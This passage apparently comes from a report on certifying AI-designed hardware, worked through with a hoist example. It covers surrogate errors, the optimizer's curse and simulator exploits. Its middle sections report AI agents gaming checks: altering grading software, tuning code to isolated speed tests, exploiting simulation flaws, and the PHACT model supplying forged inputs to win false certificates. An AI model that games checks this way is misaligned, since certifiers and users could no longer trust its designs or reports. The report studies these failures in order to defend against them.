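Fatigue is much less settled. Glaessgen and colleagues report gaps in the methods for showing that critical, fatigue-dominated parts comply with the rules. They also report that much is still unknown about how flaws form and affect performance. Most commercial packages also lack tools for assessing uncertainty. For now, anyone who wants to show that a printed arm will survive 100,000 lifts should rely mainly on fatigue tests.

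Simulation will probably enter certification gradually. Park (2024), in *Additive Manufactured Hardware Qualification and Certification at NASA*, recommends introducing it step by step, and considers it ready to be used in the near term when deciding whether to accept finished parts. For example, simulation could help inspectors work out which flaws their equipment would detect in a complicated shape. Park also expects NASA to make more use of generative AI to design printed parts, which will increase demand for such methods.

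### What German authorities accepted from BMW

According to BMW Group's *Hybrid homologation of the future* (2026), the German Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) has recognised the company's virtual crash tests as equivalent to some of the physical tests required to approve a new car. The inspection company TÜV SÜD audited the method beforehand. BMW says it is the first car maker to replace some physical tests with simulations in Germany. The announcement does not name the tests or give the accuracy that the authorities required, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the standard was.

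BMW has been comparing its simulations with physical tests for about twenty years, and has been developing the method for approval since 2024. It ran around 90,000 simulations for the latest 7 Series. A complex simulation takes about 30 hours on roughly 300 processors.

This record is probably why the case is persuasive. A new BMW is likely to resemble cars that the company has already crashed, so the simulation doesn't have to extrapolate very far. BMW Group also calls the approach "hybrid" because physical tests remain part of it. The decision is good evidence that a regulator will accept simulation from an experienced manufacturer for some tests. It is much weaker evidence that a regulator would accept simulation of an unfamiliar structure from an AI system with no such history.

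BMW also works with the AI company Mistral on a project that BMW Group (2026) describes as a way to analyse virtual crash tests faster during development. This project is separate from the KBA's recognition of the simulations.

### Surrogate models as evidence

A surrogate model is a fast, learned approximation of a slower physics simulation. Luminary (2026), which sells such models, announced one for car crashes that gives results in seconds instead of the usual 10 to 12 hours. The company trained it on 5,000 simulations based on a 2010 Toyota Yaris and reports a root mean square error below 3%.

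That figure may understate the error in a real crash. The surrogate learned from simulations, so even a perfect copy of them would include their errors. If the surrogate is within 3% of the simulation and the simulation is within 5% of a real crash, the surrogate could be about 8% off. A root mean square error is also a kind of average, so it can hide a large error at one point. A model that is exact at 99 points out of 100 and wrong by 30% at the last has a root mean square error of 3%, and the metal may break at that last point.

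Luminary doesn't report the model's error on cars unlike those in the training data, but it expects a manufacturer that has trained the model on sport utility vehicles to need about 600 more simulations for its first sedan. The model evidently can't be trusted on a new class of car without new data.

The hoist's arm shows how quickly the error can grow. Suppose an engineer calculates the stress in arms 50 mm wide and 55, 62.5 and 70 mm high under a still load of 200 kg, then draws a parabola through the three results. This surrogate is wrong by less than 0.3% anywhere between 55 and 70 mm. An AI trying to save weight then proposes a height of 37 mm. The surrogate predicts a stress of 142 MPa and a safety factor of 1.69, so the arm meets the required 1.5. The full formula gives 172 MPa and a factor of 1.40, so the arm should be rejected.

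A mathematical bound would have exposed the problem. For a parabola through three points, the error at height h is at most

(M/6) × |(h − 55)(h − 62.5)(h − 70)|

where M is the largest size of the stress's third derivative over the heights concerned. Inside the tested range, the bound is about 0.3 MPa. At 37 mm it is about 206 MPa, which is larger than the predicted stress and therefore useless as evidence.

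Here M comes from a known formula. For a complicated simulation, someone would have to prove a limit on how abruptly the result can change, which is difficult for a crash in which parts suddenly buckle.

Engineers can also estimate a surrogate's error by sampling. If they run the full simulation on 299 randomly chosen designs and every error is below 5%, they can be 95% confident that the error is below 5% for at least 99% of designs chosen in the same way. But an AI doesn't choose its final proposal at random, and optimisers tend to select designs that look good because of the surrogate's error.

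A third possibility is to check each answer separately, as Dovelos's checker does for electrical simulations. A similar checker for structures could take a neural network's prediction of how the arm bends, along with a set of stresses that exactly balances the load, and compute a bound on the prediction's error. The stresses from a network would seldom balance the load exactly, so ordinary software would first have to correct them. The bound would cover only the error in solving the equations, so it would not replace a test on real metal.

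NASA's handbook allows surrogates, but a learned surrogate used for a critical decision must go through the same assessment of credibility and risk as any other model. A surrogate has all the assumptions and limitations of the simulation it is based on, plus its own. Under the standard, a surrogate can reach a validation level by matching a more detailed simulation, but only if that simulation meets the conditions for the same level.

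The assessment also has to cover the training data. NASA suggests showing that there is enough of it, that it includes abnormal conditions, and that the model hasn't learned coincidental patterns. Data can also be too clean, which leaves the model unable to handle noisy measurements. If a supplier keeps the training data secret, a proper assessment may be impossible.

A certificate rarely needs to depend on a surrogate. The AI can use one to search through thousands of designs, and an engineer can then run the full simulation on the design it selects. Twelve hours of computing is acceptable for a single final design.

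### Whether the world model may be a neural network

Worden would exclude neural networks from the world model because he believes no tractable theory of a large network is possible. The facts in a world model should also stay the same unless there is a good reason to change them, and he thinks nobody could prove that a neural network meets this requirement. He would build the model with conventional software and use probabilities to avoid overconfidence.

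Worden's demand is easiest to meet for machines, because established physical theories have fairly precise limits. Newton's laws, for example, work at speeds far below that of light. He also wants the world model to cover people, but concedes that theories of social behaviour have vague limits and predict poorly. The equations for the hoist's arm are already written as conventional software, but a model of whether workers will stand under the load would be much harder to build that way.

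In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026), a researcher at the University of York, is less opposed to learned models. Zou argues that they can predict well but usually don't represent the assumptions, uncertainty bounds, causes and operating limits that a safety argument needs. For example, a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility without showing how safety would change if visibility got worse.

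The hoist could have the same problem. Suppose a network learns from the records of human operators, who lower heavy loads slowly. Heavy loads in these records stop in a short distance, so the network may predict short stopping distances for heavy loads at any speed. That prediction becomes dangerous once an AI-written program moves heavy loads at full speed. More records from the same operators wouldn't help much, because they would contain few examples of heavy loads moving fast.

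Bengio proposes keeping several theories, each with a probability, and the two explanations for the arm's extra sag show how this would work in practice. Suppose a tilting wall and a soft alloy seem equally likely at first. The gauge should read 106 MPa if the wall is tilting and 113 MPa if the alloy is soft, and it actually reads 104. If readings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 MPa, this reading is about 72 times as likely with a tilting wall as with a soft alloy. The probability of a soft alloy falls to about 1.4%, but the model still includes that possibility when predicting how the next arm will behave.

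This is more cautious than choosing one theory, but it works only if the true explanation is on the list. If the actual cause is a loose bolt, the calculation will still divide all the probability between the wall and the alloy. The software check that Worden recommends for such reasoning could show that the calculation follows from its assumptions, but finding out whether those assumptions are true requires measurements.

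The Columbia accident complicates Worden's position. Engineers could read the Crater formula, but they still couldn't rely on it outside the tests it was based on. Worden could fairly reply that a formula fitted to a few tests is not an established theory. The important question is then whether there is a reason to expect a model to hold in untested cases. There is for the equations for bending, because they follow from the balance of forces and from measured properties of the metal, but not for a formula or a network merely fitted to data.

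A learned model can still be useful where there is no good physical formula, such as for how a brake's grip changes with heat and wear. Suppose tests show that the hoist's brake always provides at least 1 m/s² of deceleration under permitted conditions. The safety proof can use that figure and ignore the learned model. The workshop can use the model's predictions to help decide when to replace the brake, and a wrong prediction doesn't invalidate the proof as long as the brake still meets the tested minimum.

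## Designs that exploit errors in the check

Even a validated model has a small error for each design, and these errors matter more when an AI system uses the model to choose among thousands of designs. If an engineer draws one arm for the hoist and then calculates its strength, the result is about as likely to be too low as too high. But if the AI scores 1,000 arms and submits the one with the highest score, that score is probably too high, because an arm is more likely to come first if the model overestimates its strength.

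### How much stronger the winner looks than it is

Suppose the 1,000 arms are in fact equally strong. The check misjudges each arm's strength by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5%, and the errors are independent. They average zero over all the arms, but the winner is simply the arm with the largest error. For errors that follow a normal distribution, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, approximate the average size of the largest of n errors, in standard deviations, as

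(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

For 1,000 arms this is 3.24, and 3.24 × 5% is about 16%, so on average the submitted arm looks about 16% stronger than it is.

Suppose each of these arms has a true safety factor of 1.35 and the specification requires 1.5. An arm that an engineer designed independently passes only if the check overstates its strength by more than 11%, which happens about 1.3% of the time. Among the AI's 1,000 arms, about 13 pass, and the best appears to have a factor of 1.57. The check is equally accurate in both cases, but a pass is much weaker evidence of safety for an arm selected from the AI's 1,000.

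Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect for decisions in general in *The Optimizer's Curse*. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes it from a related error, the gap between the winner's score and the true value of the best candidate. Either error may matter in experiments, which are the subject of that paper. Only the optimizer's curse matters for the hoist, because safety depends on the arm that is built.

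The 16% is for designs of equal quality with independent errors. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that relaxes both assumptions. Let s be the standard deviation of the true differences between designs, e that of the errors specific to each design, and κ the 3.24 from above. If any error common to all the designs averages zero, the winner's score overstates its quality by an average of

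κe² / √(s² + e²)

| The 1,000 arms | Winner's real lead over the average arm | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Equally strong, independent errors of 5% | 0 | 16% |
| True strengths vary by 5%, independent errors of 5% | 11% | 11% |
| True strengths vary by 10%, independent errors of 5% | 29% | 7% |
| Equally strong, errors of 5% with a correlation of 0.5 | 0 | 11% |

Real differences in value between the options reduce the overstatement, because the winner is then chosen partly for its true value. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper shows that the overstatement shrinks slowly as these differences grow. With three options of equal value, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average shortfall is still 0.54. The original paper gave the second figure as 0.22 because of an error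 in the simulation.

Correlated errors also reduce the overstatement, but the error shared by all the designs remains. If the model makes every arm look 5% too strong, the AI may well pick the right arm, but its certificate will still be 5% too optimistic. Detecting this takes a measurement, because comparing the arms with each other can't reveal it. In practice, families of similar designs often share errors. For example, a coarse mesh may make all arms with a hole near the wall look too strong, and an AI that improves its best design in small steps can drift into that family and stay there.

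Hu and Tang measured the effect in AI models that rewrote their own instructions and kept whichever version scored better on a fixed set of test questions. With 16 questions, the final score overstated the model's real accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, which measure accuracy more precisely, the overstatement was 1 to 5 points.

### Simulator faults and a strange circuit

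Random errors of 5% in a simulator are mild. A fault can make a few designs look far better than they are, and a search that keeps the best scores will then concentrate on those designs.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases of designs exploiting simulator errors, reported by researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, which change designs at random and copy the ones that score best. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated swimming creatures. His simulator calculated motion in short time steps and became inaccurate when something moved fast, so creatures that twitched small body parts gained energy from nothing and moved through the water at high speed. Another simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The algorithm produced robots with very few cells, which sank into the ground between steps and moved along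 when the simulator pushed them back out.

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a program to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and almost immediately got nearly perfect scores. The simulator had an overflow error, like the one in the hoist's braking routine. Some programs applied a force so large that the simulator recorded it as zero and treated it as harmless to the aircraft and pilot. In another project, an algorithm searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms put them all at the same point. After the physicists corrected their energy model, the algorithm found another impossible arrangement, and they ended the collaboration.

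These are the best of 90 submitted stories, so they don't show how often algorithms exploit a check. They do show that an algorithm can exploit one without any intent to deceive, since these algorithms had no representation of the simulator.

Testing candidates on real hardware removes the simulator, but the search can still produce designs that depend on the conditions of the test. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm configured 100 cells of a reprogrammable chip to tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one. Many people thought this was impossible because the cells had no clock and each responds in a few billionths of a second. The algorithm loaded every candidate onto the chip and measured its output. After two to three weeks, the best circuit worked perfectly as far as Thompson could see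 on an oscilloscope.

Thompson then froze as many cells as he could without changing the circuit's behaviour. The other 32 affected its behaviour, but some of them had no connection through which they could affect the output. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. The chip's digital description includes neither effect, so a verifier that relied on it would have treated those cells as irrelevant.

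The circuit's score was accurate for that chip in that laboratory. The circuit worked over the 10 °C range that the chip was exposed to during the search, but its output became unsteady when Thompson heated or cooled the chip beyond that range. When he moved the design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

### Mesh errors and surrogates

Engineers have known for decades that optimisers exploit the finite element mesh. In topology optimisation, software decides how much material to put in each element of a block, usually to make the structure as stiff as possible for its weight. Pimanov and Oseledets (2017), in *Robust topology optimization using a posteriori error estimator*, show that for a wide class of these problems

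true cost = computed cost + (numerical error)²

where the cost measures how far the structure gives under its load, and the error is measured by its energy. The computed cost is therefore never higher than the true one. The best parabola for the hoist's arm was wrong in the same direction, since it gave a lower limit on the sag.

Suppose the software minimizes an objective whose true value is 100 for one arm and 110 for another, with squared errors of 2 and 20. Subtracting the errors gives computed values of 98 and 90, so the software picks the worse arm because the mesh represents it so badly. The typical result is a checkerboard, a pattern of solid and empty elements in which the solid ones touch only at their corners. *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* (2022) attributes checkerboards to simple elements that make the pattern artificially stiff.

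Refining the mesh afterwards exposes the problem but doesn't fix it quickly. In *Regularization of topology optimization problem by the FEM a posteriori error estimator* (2017), Pimanov and Oseledets refined the mesh of a checkerboard design from 8,192 elements to 256 times as many. The design's computed score kept getting worse, while the estimated error hardly changed. Their method includes an estimate of the numerical error as a penalty in the score during the search, so that being hard to simulate doesn't give a design an advantage. In their tests on a heat conduction problem with similar mathematics, even a small penalty eliminated the checkerboards.

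The model of the material can have gaps too. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) ran the industrial optimiser Tosca on a magnesium stent, a tube that holds a blood vessel open. Tosca was set to reduce the peak stress on the surfaces it could reshape, and it lowered this by 39%. But strain built up in neighbouring patches that the setup kept fixed, and in one element it reached 2.7 times the highest strain covered by the material data. Beyond that point, the model holds the stress constant however far the metal stretches, so a stress target doesn't reflect the extra strain. The strain measure that the researchers cared about improved by only 10% before it drifted back. They acknowledge that an expert with a different setup might well have done better.

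Surrogates add more errors that an optimiser can exploit. *ShapeBench* (2026) includes a neural network that predicts the airflow around a wing section. In ordinary conditions, its drag predictions differ from those of a more detailed solver by as little as 0.37% on average. When optimisers searched for the wing section with the highest ratio of lift to drag, the network was about 9% off for the final design and about 18% off for some earlier ones. Part of this discrepancy comes from dividing predicted lift by predicted drag, which amplifies errors. When designs had to perform well in several conditions at once, the error for the best ones was at most 2.67%. On another task, all the optimisers produced cars with visibly unrealistic, drooping tails and very low reported drag.

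One defence is to keep the search where the surrogate is reliable. In *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026), a search without that limit lowered the predicted objective value for a short landing by a further 17%, but the surrogate's confidence in the prediction fell almost to zero. *HFORD* (2026), which concerns components on radio chips, uses the term "optimization illusion" for such results, where the surrogate does well on test designs but the optimum fails when engineers simulate it properly.

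### AI agents on engineering tasks

Language models still produce such designs despite their considerable knowledge of physics. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026), a search guided by a language model looked for arrangements of solar panels that collect more light. The first runs scored extremely well, but some of the winning structures had tiers that floated unattached in the air, and others exploited the coarse steps in the optics simulator. The researchers used a coding agent to find the violations and patch the scoring or the simulator, then repeated the search. This is sensible, but a patch fixes only an exploit that somebody has noticed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of similar cases, advises researchers to keep distrusting a new objective even after extensive testing.

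Two studies report how often AI agents exploit errors in a check. One of them, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), had agents speed up small programs for graphics chips. The agents saw only how fast each program ran in isolation. The researchers then inserted the programs into the training of real neural networks to measure how much of the speedup remained. They counted the original agent as exploiting the measurement in 55% of 38 cases. A later version of that agent, produced by many rounds of automated improvement, did so in 32%, compared with 39% for an agent designed by people.

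*OWE-Bench* (2026) found a much lower rate. In 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%), agents tried to raise the score without doing the engineering work, for example by altering the grading software. The rates differ partly because the studies use different definitions. An agent can tune a program to an isolated speed test in good faith, but the gain may still disappear in real use.

An accidental result in the stent project suggests that it helps an AI to know what a part is for. Starostina and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the results for the original stent and asked for a better design. It proposed struts of uniform width, which lowered the strain by 7.5%. When they gave it the same numbers without the physics, it moved a link away from one of the supports that hold the simulated stent in place. Those supports artificially strain the metal near them, so the change avoided a flaw in the simulation. It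 brought no gain, and the stent shortened 66% more as it expanded. They ran each version only once, so the evidence is anecdotal.

### The PHACT experiment

An AI can also pass a check by changing the question. Vyas and Stoev studied this in *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (2026), using a system called PHACT, published in June. A language model proposes a design, and an engine, made of ordinary code for published equations, calculates whether the design meets the goal. If it doesn't, the engine reports which law the design violates and by how much, and the model tries again. The outcome is "certified", "impossible" if distinct attempts keep failing for the same reason, or "unknown" if the engine doesn't cover the goal.

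Vyas and Stoev wrote ten feasible goals and five impossible ones for each of five domains. The proposer was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now an old model.

| Domain | Typical goal | Feasible goals certified |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | Size rotors for a given hover thrust | 8 of 10 |
| DNA | Design a strand that is stable at a given temperature | 8 of 10 |
| Astrophysics | Verify a property of two orbiting bodies | 9 of 10 |
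| Electronics | Size a filter for a given frequency | 10 of 10 |
| Drug formulation | Design particles that don't clump together | 9 of 10 |

PHACT succeeded in 44 of 50 cases. Without the engine, the same model produced valid designs for 26. None of PHACT's six failures was a false certificate. Two runs timed out, the model stalled in three, and in one it declared a feasible goal impossible.

The impossible goals show how a certificate can go wrong. In one, the model must verify that two masses, 36 and 29 times that of the Sun, have a chirp mass of 50 solar masses. The chirp mass is a combination of the two masses that shapes their gravitational-wave signal, and for this pair it is 28.1. In one version of the system, the model submits both the masses and the value to be confirmed, so it can submit two masses of about 57.4, whose chirp mass is 50. The engine then certifies a correct calculation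 for the wrong pair. In the other version, the engine takes the masses from the goal and calculates the chirp mass itself.

| Trials on impossible goals | False certificates when the model supplies the value | When the engine derives it |
|---|---|---|
| Three astrophysics goals, five runs each | 10 of 15 | Not reported |
| The same, with more random sampling | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| The same as the first row, with an old engine bug put back | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
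| All 25 goals, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| All 25 goals, Llama 3.3 70B | 1 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

The right-hand column totals no failures in 80 trials. Comparing that with 10 in 15 exaggerates the difference, because Vyas and Stoev chose the astrophysics goals for being the easiest to forge. On the full set of goals, the comparison is two or one against none, which could easily be chance. Even 80 independent trials without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 3.7%, with 95% confidence, and many of these trials repeated the same few goals.

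The interface provides a better argument. Let x₀ be the inputs that the goal fixes, d the part of the design that the model may choose, and f the engine's equations. The engine calculates f(x₀, d) and compares the result with the specification, so the model can affect the result only through d. The chirp-mass goal has no d, so the engine gets 28.1 whatever the model writes and can't certify 50. This would still be true if the model were much more capable or made a million attempts. The argument assumes that the engine's code works as described, that somebody entered x₀ correctly, and that the model can't affect the result except through d.

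For the hoist, x₀ includes the 200 kg load, the allowance for jerks and the strength of the alloy, and d is the shape of the arm. The 25 × 60 mm arm failed with a safety factor of 1.47. If the AI could enter the alloy's strength as 250 MPa instead of 240, the same arm would pass with 1.53.

This argument does not require f to be true. Suppose the engine contains only the formula for bending stress. Even with every input fixed, it would certify the 6.25 × 130 mm arm with a safety factor of 1.72, jerks included, although that arm buckles at about 91 kg. An AI looking for light arms would tend to find this one. Vyas and Stoev state this limit, and also suggest that a learned surrogate could serve as the engine where no formula exists. A long search could then exploit the surrogate's errors, as in the wing sections. The experiment hardly tests this, because the model usually reached a certified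 design in only one or two calls to the engine.

In other results, safety did not imply usefulness. Llama 3.3 70B obtained certificates for only 33 of the 50 feasible goals, mostly because it stalled after a rejection. A much smaller Llama model never reached a verdict on any impossible goal, so it forged nothing, even in the version that allows forgery. Permission to refuse was not enough by itself. Without the engine, Gemini gave designs that passed the engine's check for 7 of the 25 impossible goals. When the prompt allowed it to answer "impossible", it did so for only 2, but it also refused four feasible goals. For the filters and chirp masses, a simple solver without a language model succeeded every time. Vyas and Stoev, who work for the company that funded the study, supplied all the goals.

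### What the remedies achieve

Fixing the inputs takes almost no effort, so any checker should do it. The checker's code and data must also be inaccessible to the proposer. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved program that deleted the files holding the correct answers, after which the test gave perfect scores to that program and all its competitors. In *OWE-Bench*, tampering never raised a score, because the grader used its own clean copy of the code. Starostina and colleagues closed two smaller loopholes in their rules. They count a design that crashes the simulation as a failure, and they set limits in absolute terms, because a longer stent shortens by a smaller percentage without being any better.

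When a check uses a proven bound, no unsafe design passes if the world model is a sound overapproximation and the verifier is correct, however many designs the AI tries. The AI can still find a bug in the verifier or an effect that the model leaves out. Most calculations of strength near holes and corners are estimates, so a larger search makes a false pass more likely, and the certifying body needs another safeguard.

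If a second solver's errors are independent of the first's, it is no more likely to overestimate the strength of the winning design than of any other, so the arm that looked 16% too strong will look about right on average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the arm will still look about 8% too strong on average. Two finite element solvers that both assume a perfectly rigid wall make the same mistake, so the second solver should use different assumptions where possible.

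The certifying body also has to withhold the second solver from the search. An arm with a true safety factor of 1.35 has a 1.3% chance of passing a fresh check with a 5% error. If the AI can submit 50 such arms, the chance that at least one passes is 48%. *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026) uses a detailed solver for designs that its surrogate's training data cover poorly, with a 2.5% limit on the discrepancy. This improves the search but makes the detailed solver part of it, so the final design still needs a check from outside the search.

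Starostina and colleagues tested one of GPT-6 Astra's stents in an independent model that they had withheld from the AI. The stent had 25% less strain than the original in the model used for the search, but 14% less in the withheld model, where its most damaged spot also carried 63% less damage. Part of the drop from 25% to 14% comes from differences between the models, because the second used another alloy and also simulated squeezing the stent onto its balloon. Selection bias probably played a small part, since the AI tried only about 15 designs and rebuilding a design changed its score by at most about 2.5%. Simulating the squeezing also revealed drawbacks that the search had never measured. The new stent needed about 16% more force to squeeze, and more of its metal passed the damage threshold when it was fully expanded.

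**Larger margins.** The required safety factor can rise with the number of designs the AI tried. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives √(2 ln n) as an upper bound on the average largest error among n designs, in standard deviations. For 1,000 arms and errors with a standard deviation of 5%, the bound is 18.6%. Raising the required factor by that much, from 1.5 to 1.78, would be enough in about nine searches in ten. For a million arms, the requirement would be 1.89. A solid arm can meet the 1.78 requirement if it is about 9% taller, which takes about 9% more metal.

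However, the formula assumes normally distributed errors and a known number of candidates. No reasonable margin covers a simulator that records an enormous force as zero. The number of candidates is also hard to know when an AI has discarded most of its ideas before anyone logged them. Hu and Tang instead reduce the winner's apparent lead by an estimate of how much of it is luck. In one test with 16 questions, this cut the average error from 5.0 percentage points to 0.6. Their method needs good estimates of how much the candidates really differ and how noisy the check is.

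**Physical tests.** If the workshop builds the chosen arm and it holds 375 kg, which is the permitted load times 1.25 for jerks and 1.5 for safety, then it won't buckle at 91 kg. The test includes whatever the equations left out. The workshop has to test the chosen design itself, because earlier tests of ordinary arms can't reveal an error that affects only this one.

Thompson's circuit shows why testing one specimen under one set of conditions isn't enough. Thompson proposed evolving later circuits on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. The workshop could similarly test hoist arms made from several batches of alloy, in hot and cold conditions and with the load swinging.

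A control program could also behave differently during a test than in normal use. Lehman and colleagues report that Charles Ofria tested simulated organisms separately, with fixed inputs, to try to eliminate those that replicated too fast. The organisms evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating during the test. Varying the inputs helped but didn't solve the problem, so he had to track replication during normal operation. An inspector could likewise record the hoist's ordinary lifts instead of relying on an announced test.

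If an arm fails its test and the AI revises it, the test becomes part of the search too. But few workshops will build 1,000 arms. If they build three equally strong ones and measure each with an error of 5%, the one that tests strongest will look only about 4% stronger than it is.

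## What a certification case contains

The hoist's engineers now have a proof about its control program, stress calculations for the arm, a model of the brake and several sets of measurements. A certifying body can't judge these results one at a time, because a valid proof may depend on an assumption that nobody tested. It needs a structured argument, with its evidence and assumptions, for how the results together support the conclusion that the hoist is safe enough for a stated use. This is the certification case, which many industries call a safety case or an assurance case.

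*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) notes that safety-critical industries have used such cases for over fifty years. A case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. At that length, a reviewer needs a clear structure to find the weak parts.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

NCC Group (2026) quotes an international standard that defines assurance as grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved. Assurance is therefore always about a particular claim. For the hoist, the top claim might be that design 7 is safe enough to lift up to 200 kg in an indoor workshop, 100,000 times.

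In the claims-arguments-evidence format, engineers use an argument to split the top claim into smaller ones, such as that the load won't fall and that the hook won't hit the end stop. They keep splitting until each claim is small enough for a test, a proof or other evidence to support it directly. The result is a tree with the evidence at the bottom.

Splitting the claim by hazard works only if the list of hazards is complete. In many cases the smaller claims strongly suggest the larger one without guaranteeing it, so a hazard can go unnoticed. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist in London, and John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, proposed a stricter method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They ask that each step be deductive, so that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. This usually requires the engineer to add a side claim, such as "these are all the hazards",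 and support it like any other claim.

The method allows five kinds of step:

- **Decomposition** splits a claim into parts, such as one for each hazard.
- **Concretion** makes a claim precise. "The hook doesn't hit the end stop" becomes "the gap is always at least 20 mm".
- **Substitution** replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, such as source code with machine code.
- **Calculation** derives one quantity from others, such as the stopping distance from the speed, delay and deceleration.
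- **Evidence incorporation** connects a claim to a test, a proof or a review.

Measurements seldom show exactly what a certification case has to establish. For example, the measurement "The arm held a still load of 200 kg" hardly supports the claim "The arm has a safety factor of at least 1.5", because an arm with a factor of 1.1 would also have passed. Bloomfield and Rushby judge evidence by comparing how likely it is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. Suppose an arm with a safety factor of at least 1.5 passes the 200 kg test 99% of the time and an arm with a lower factor passes 95% of the time. The ratio is 1.04, so passing is almost worthless as evidence for the claim. If the figures for a 375 kg test are 99% and 5%, the ratio is about 20.

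Asking the same question also reveals outdated evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a tool for judging test results. Engineers had checked the tool against the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, that check provides no evidence about the changed parts. A log of good stops under an old version of the hoist's program has the same weakness.

### Recorded doubts

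Engineers also record reasons why the case might be wrong, which *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls defeaters. Some contradict a claim, and others show that its evidence is too weak. The paper treats a claim as unsupported as soon as someone attaches a defeater to it. If investigation confirms the defeater, the engineers have to change the device or the argument. If it is a false alarm, they keep it in the case with the explanation, because a later reviewer may have the same worry. They can also accept a minor problem by recording it in the case as a residual doubt. The case is good enough when no remaining credible doubt could change the decision.

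A long list of doubts can make an argument look more thoroughly examined than it is. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of doubts that have this effect, which it calls "confidence-inflating" defeaters. It proposes recording why someone raised or dismissed each doubt, what assumption that judgement depends on, and how serious the problem would be.

### The contents, item by item

For a device designed by AI, the case should contain at least the following.

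| Item | Entry for the hoist | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and limits | Up to 200 kg, indoors, 100,000 lifts | Defines the top claim |
| Hazards and specification | Hazard analysis, 20 mm gap, safety factor of 1.5, record of who approved them | Connects harm to conditions that a verifier can check |
| Exact design files and their provenance | Drawings, code, AI model and prompts | Identifies the device and helps people trace errors |
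| Theory of the device | How the arm bends and how the hook stops | Explains why the results extend to untested loads and speeds |
| World model and its domain of validity | Equations, with tested ranges for load, temperature and braking | Shows where the analyses apply |
| Proofs and analyses | Proof files, mesh studies, names and versions of the checking tools | Lets a reviewer repeat the checks |
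| Validation and physical tests | Strain readings, brake tests, 375 kg load test | Tests the model and catches effects it omits |
| Record of the search | Number of arms scored, and the check that scored them | Allows for selection bias |
| Manufacturing checks | Arm dimensions, alloy batch, installed program | Connects the design to the machine delivered |
| Assumptions and who watches each | "The brake grips within 0.1 s", watched by the maintenance manager | Makes it likely that someone notices a failed assumption |
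| Conditions that void the certificate | Outdoor use, a different brake, a disabled limit switch | Tells users when to stop relying on it |
| Change control and in-service monitoring | List of checks to repeat after each kind of change, log of every stop | Keeps the case accurate after delivery |

Most of these items would also belong in the case for a hoist designed by people. The main addition for an AI-designed hoist is the record of the search. Provenance also needs more detail, because nobody can ask the designer what happened.

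Tan's wing-spar study gives an example of a provenance record. Before the AI wrote its drawing program, Tan calculated a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, for each of 61 files, including the criteria, material data and core tools. A check after the run found all 61 unchanged. Tan also recorded the model, the prompt and a problem with one setting. The plan called for "High" reasoning effort, but the interface offered no way to enforce it. This didn't weaken the checks on the spar, though it would matter to anyone using the run to judge the model.

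Complete records don't guarantee a favourable result, since three of the study's 17 units of work still ended with a question that needed human judgement.

### A doubt that changes the hoist

Putting the results in one place can expose conflicts between them. Zou warns that uncertainty and operating limits may mean different things in simulations, runtime monitors and safety cases, and the hoist has this problem.

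The braking proof assumes that the brake slows the hook by at least 1 m/s². The monitor is supposed to detect a weaker brake by raising an alarm if the measured speed falls by less than 0.08 m/s in the first 0.1 s of braking. If the brake has weakened to 0.7 m/s², the speed falls by only 0.07 m/s, but because of sensor error the monitor may measure a fall of 0.09 m/s and raise no alarm. The hook then needs 0.05 + 0.5²/(2 × 0.7), or about 0.229 m, to stop. It has only 0.20 m, so it hits the end stop at 0.2 m/s.

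The earlier calculations were correct, but they used a worn brake that decelerates at 0.5 m/s², which the monitor always detects. The monitor is certain to detect a worn brake only below 0.6 m/s². The proof doesn't cover a brake between 0.6 and 1 m/s², and the monitor may miss it.

One remedy is to start braking 0.28 m from the end stop instead of 0.20 m. At a deceleration of 0.6 m/s², the hook then stops about 22 mm short. At any lower deceleration the alarm is certain to go off, and even if the main brake fails completely, an emergency brake that provides 1 m/s² by itself stops the hook 30 mm short. The drawback is that each lift towards the end stop starts slowing down 8 cm earlier.

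The change also affects the program. Its braking routine has to assume 600 mm/s² instead of 1,000, so its contract changes from 2,000d ≥ v² to 1,200d ≥ v². Engineers have to prove the new routine correct and check the barrier certificate again. The proof about the old routine is still valid, but it no longer supports the claim the case needs. The arm's calculations don't use the braking point, so they can stay as they are unless the earlier braking changes how the load jerks.

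### Proof, measurement and judgement

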